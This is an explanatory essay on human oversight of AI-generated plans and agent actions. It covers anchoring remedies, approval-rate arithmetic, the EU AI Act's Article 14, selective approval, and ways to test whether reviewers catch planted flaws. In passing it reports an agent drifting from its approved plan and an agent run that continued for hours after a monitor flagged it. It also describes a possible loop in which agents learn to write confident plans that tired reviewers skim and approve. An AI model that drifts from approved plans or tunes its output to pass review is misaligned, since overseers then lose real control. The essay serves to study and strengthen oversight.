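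A second study found that the effects of anchoring and considering the opposite are additive. Roughly, arguing against the anchor shifts the estimate but doesn't weaken the anchor's effect. If the software's finish time makes a dispatcher's estimate 30 minutes too early and the arguments against it make the estimate 20 minutes later, it is still 10 minutes too early. Stronger arguments could make it too late. Selective accessibility, the explanation that inspired this remedy, is now in doubt, but the remedy could still work for a different reason.

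Mussweiler and colleagues told people what to consider for each question. They did not test whether people who learn the general strategy will apply it unprompted, as a supervisor would have to do if the software didn't prompt them. A prompt such as "What would make this bridge unusable today?" is closer to what they tested than a general reminder to think critically. Waypoint's list of assumptions could help developers in a similar way, by giving them specific statements to argue against.

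Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI about a critical finding. That might make them take good advice more seriously, but it would also make agreement the easier choice. To prevent early commitment, a planner would need to ask supervisors for a reason against the plan before they accept it. If it asked every time, people would probably learn to type anything that let them continue.

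A supervisor who sincerely tries to list what could go wrong with a plan may still miss its flaw. A new dispatcher may accept a route after listing traffic, weather and a slow driver, but not the bridge along the way. A dispatcher who does think of the bridge still has to check it, since an unverified doubt could lead them to reject a sound route.

### Matching the remedy to the plan

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't establish which remedy works best. The last column is an inference from what each remedy requires.

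| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Plans it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the plan | Less agreement with wrong advice; little or no gain in overall accuracy | Good advice ignored; work of making a first answer | High-stakes plans with one or two decisive choices |
| Allow more time | More errors caught in a small experiment; no overall gain in a larger one | Slower decisions | Plans with evidence at hand that takes time to read |
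| Show the best plan of each kind | Proposed by Layton and colleagues but not tested | More to read; fixation on the options shown | Short plans with a few clearly different options |
| Have software criticise the person's plan | Fewer misdiagnoses than with no support | The person must make the plan; false alarms | Plans that experts prefer to make themselves |
| Ask why the plan could be wrong | Weaker anchoring in experts' estimates | Time; answers that become routine | Plans with assumptions the supervisor can check |

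## What can a person's approval of a plan establish?

An approval records that a particular person authorised a plan, which is useful if someone later has to answer for the plan. Companies and regulators often treat approval as a safeguard against flawed plans too. It is one only if reviewers reject flawed plans more readily than sound ones, and you can't tell from the approval rate whether they do.

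Atlassian's engineers, for example, approved 82% of the plans HULA wrote. Nobody knows how many of HULA's plans were sound, but suppose 82 of every 100 were. Three very different reviewers could then each approve 82% of them.

| Reviewer | Sound plans approved, out of 82 | Flawed plans approved, out of 18 | Catch rate | Chance that an approved plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 82 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
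| Careful but fallible | 75 | 7 | 61% | 91% |
| Approves 82% regardless of quality | 67 | 15 | 18% | 82% |

Plans the third reviewer approves are no more likely to be sound than plans nobody has read. This reviewer rejects 18 plans, the same number as the perfect reviewer, so a manager who looked only at the totals would think the two were equally strict.

In general:

approval rate = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − d)

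Here s is the share of plans that are sound, a is the share of sound plans that the reviewer approves, and d is the catch rate. Someone who knows only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns. Watching the rate over time doesn't solve this, because a rise could mean that the plans have improved or that the reviewer has stopped reading them.

### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply these systems in a form that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to trust the output automatically or too much. Oversight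 measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the wording of Article 14 but changed when it applies. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market before then will have to comply only if their designs change significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many planners, including the parcel depot's routing software, will probably never fall under Article 14.

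Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to show that overseers catch flaws. Arguably, effective oversight implies such evidence, and the Commission's guidelines or the delayed technical standards may yet call for it. Awareness of automation bias is a much easier standard to meet. A dispatcher who knows about the bias may still have too little time to check a plan properly if twenty vans must leave by eight o'clock. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce.

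The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a non-binding statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assume that people can't approve every action an agent takes. Their principle of human oversight therefore calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The people who deploy agents can relax the approval requirements if the agents prove reliable.

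Under this principle, developers should use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax approval. It doesn't require data on the reviewers' performance, although the report discusses approval fatigue and calls for research on how oversight changes in real use. If the performance data include approvals, a reviewer who approved almost everything would make an agent look reliable, and the agent would then get more autonomy.

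### Does more approval make agents safer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate work get less practice at seeking evidence and forming their own view. They also lose track of the details because they watch the work instead of doing it. They are then least prepared for the rare difficult cases in which they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

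Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer would scrutinize those plans even less.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies, mostly of other tasks, in which extended use of AI was associated with weaker skills and less critical thinking. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from missing a flaw in a plan. The feedback loop is plausible given how developers train models, but Mitchell and colleagues don't document a case of it.

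Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long task. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools can help, but argue that explanations can become anchors and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) supports some of this caution. It tested a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

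The opposing argument is that approval works if people do it less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to classify. Software scored each action for risk and either let it run or sent it to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowered the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review.

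Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody has measured how quickly people tire of reviewing agents' actions, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. The simulation shows how more approval could make an agent less safe, but not that this happens in practice.

Selective approval makes sense even when reviewers aren't tired, because their time is limited. Suppose a dispatcher has 20 minutes to review 20 van routes, 10% of which are flawed. Four of the vans carry medical samples, and a flaw in one of their routes wastes 300 minutes, compared with 60 for any other route. A four-minute check catches 80% of flaws and a one-minute glance catches 10%. Glancing at every route would save about 22 minutes on average, while properly checking the four medical routes and one other would save about 101. The other 15 vans would leave without a review, but the dispatcher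 could record that, whereas 20 glances would produce 20 approvals that look alike.

How well this works depends on sorting the plans correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes letting an agent read a file in its own project without asking, but requiring approval for a command that changes system files. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and warns that the approach relies on an accurate classifier. In the depot example, if the software listed two of the four medical vans as ordinary and the dispatcher picked the remaining three checks at random, the average saving would fall from 101 minutes to about 69, which is still much more than the dispatcher would save by glancing at everything.

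A flaw that the planner can't detect is a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues cite Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The depot's software would not flag the canal bridge as uncertain, because its day-old data lists the bridge as open. Choosing actions by their stakes avoids this problem, but people may disagree about the stakes too. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones did.

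An agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Both sides regard expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that need human judgement. They disagree about whether someone who sees only the difficult cases will stay good at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI to maintain this skill. The most useful evidence would be how often reviewers catch errors, measured over months under each arrangement.

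### Measuring whether reviewers catch flaws

The most direct measure is the catch rate on deliberately flawed plans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes this measure for decisions that AI companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model. A company would plant flawed proposals among the real ones and record how many its staff overrode. US authorities already test airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. AI companies have had their automated monitors tested with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who work behind those monitors.

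A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate takes time. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. Someone who reviews 40 plans a week, two of them with a planted flaw, would need almost a year to see 100 planted flaws. A company could pool several reviewers' results to get an estimate sooner, but a reviewer who catches almost nothing could go unnoticed in the average. The company would also have to count the sound plans that reviewers reject and make sure that no plan with a planted flaw is ever carried out.

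Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The person who plants a flaw has to think of it first, and may choose something that stands out, such as two stops in the wrong order. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones. With 18 real flaws in 100 plans, the company would expect about 4 to get through, but about 11 would. Copying flaws that earlier reviewers missed would make the test more realistic, though it would still omit any that nobody discovered. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate detection in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

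A second measure is the share of decisive information that the reviewer opens before approving. For the van, the decisive information is the city's closure map and the date of the closure data. This measure applies to every plan, including sound ones, so it can show that a reviewer stopped checking too early even on a morning when the bridge is open. But someone has to decide in advance which information is decisive, so the measure will miss kinds of flaws that nobody has anticipated. It would also count against a dispatcher who had already heard about the closure on the radio.

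People can open the relevant information and still misunderstand it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Those who misread the evidence would have looked diligent in a log of what they opened, and asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

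The third measure is how often reviewers change a plan when late evidence contradicts it. At the depot, a closure notice could appear after the dispatcher has chosen the canal route but before the van leaves. Because the dispatcher doesn't have to look for the notice, this tests for slanted evaluation. The result needs a comparison group that sees the same notice before the plan. If 30 of 50 dispatchers change the route after a late notice, while 45 of 50 in the comparison group avoid the bridge, the difference suggests that the early plan had an effect.

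Even then, keeping the plan can be the right choice. Changing the route takes more work once the van is loaded, so a weak or doubtful notice may no longer justify it. Some late notices should therefore be irrelevant or unreliable, to identify dispatchers who abandon a good route too readily.

All of these measures can change the behavior they record. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. A dispatcher whose bonus depended on opening the closure map would open it every morning, perhaps without reading it. Planted flaws are harder to game, but a reviewer could still learn to recognize them. When a reviewer misses a flaw, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task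 or retraining.

### What happens after approval

Even a perfect review of a plan covers only what the plan contains and what the reviewer could know at the time. If a reviewer approves a route at 7:40 and the city closes a bridge on it at 8:15, the route is wrong even though the approval was sound.

Plans also leave out details that matter. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. A plan to "delete the old test files" may be sensible, but the agent could run the deletion in the wrong folder. Showing the person every command may not help, because they could miss the one that matters among hundreds.

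The risk grows with the number of actions. If each of 50 actions has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a sound plan still has about a 39% chance of at least one error. In practice, errors are often not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a faulty result, from a cascade, in which one error affects several later steps. An agent that misreads a configuration file early might make twenty wrong changes that are all consistent with one another.

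An agent can also drift from the plan, as one did in the Waypoint experiment. Detecting this requires comparing the finished work with the plan. Software can do part of the comparison, for instance by stopping the agent when it touches a file the plan doesn't list. That check would not catch an agent that changes the right files in the wrong way.

Zhu and Cai argue that people also need to be able to pause an agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. If the agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified and can't control the outcome. Intervention during the work can also be delayed. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours.
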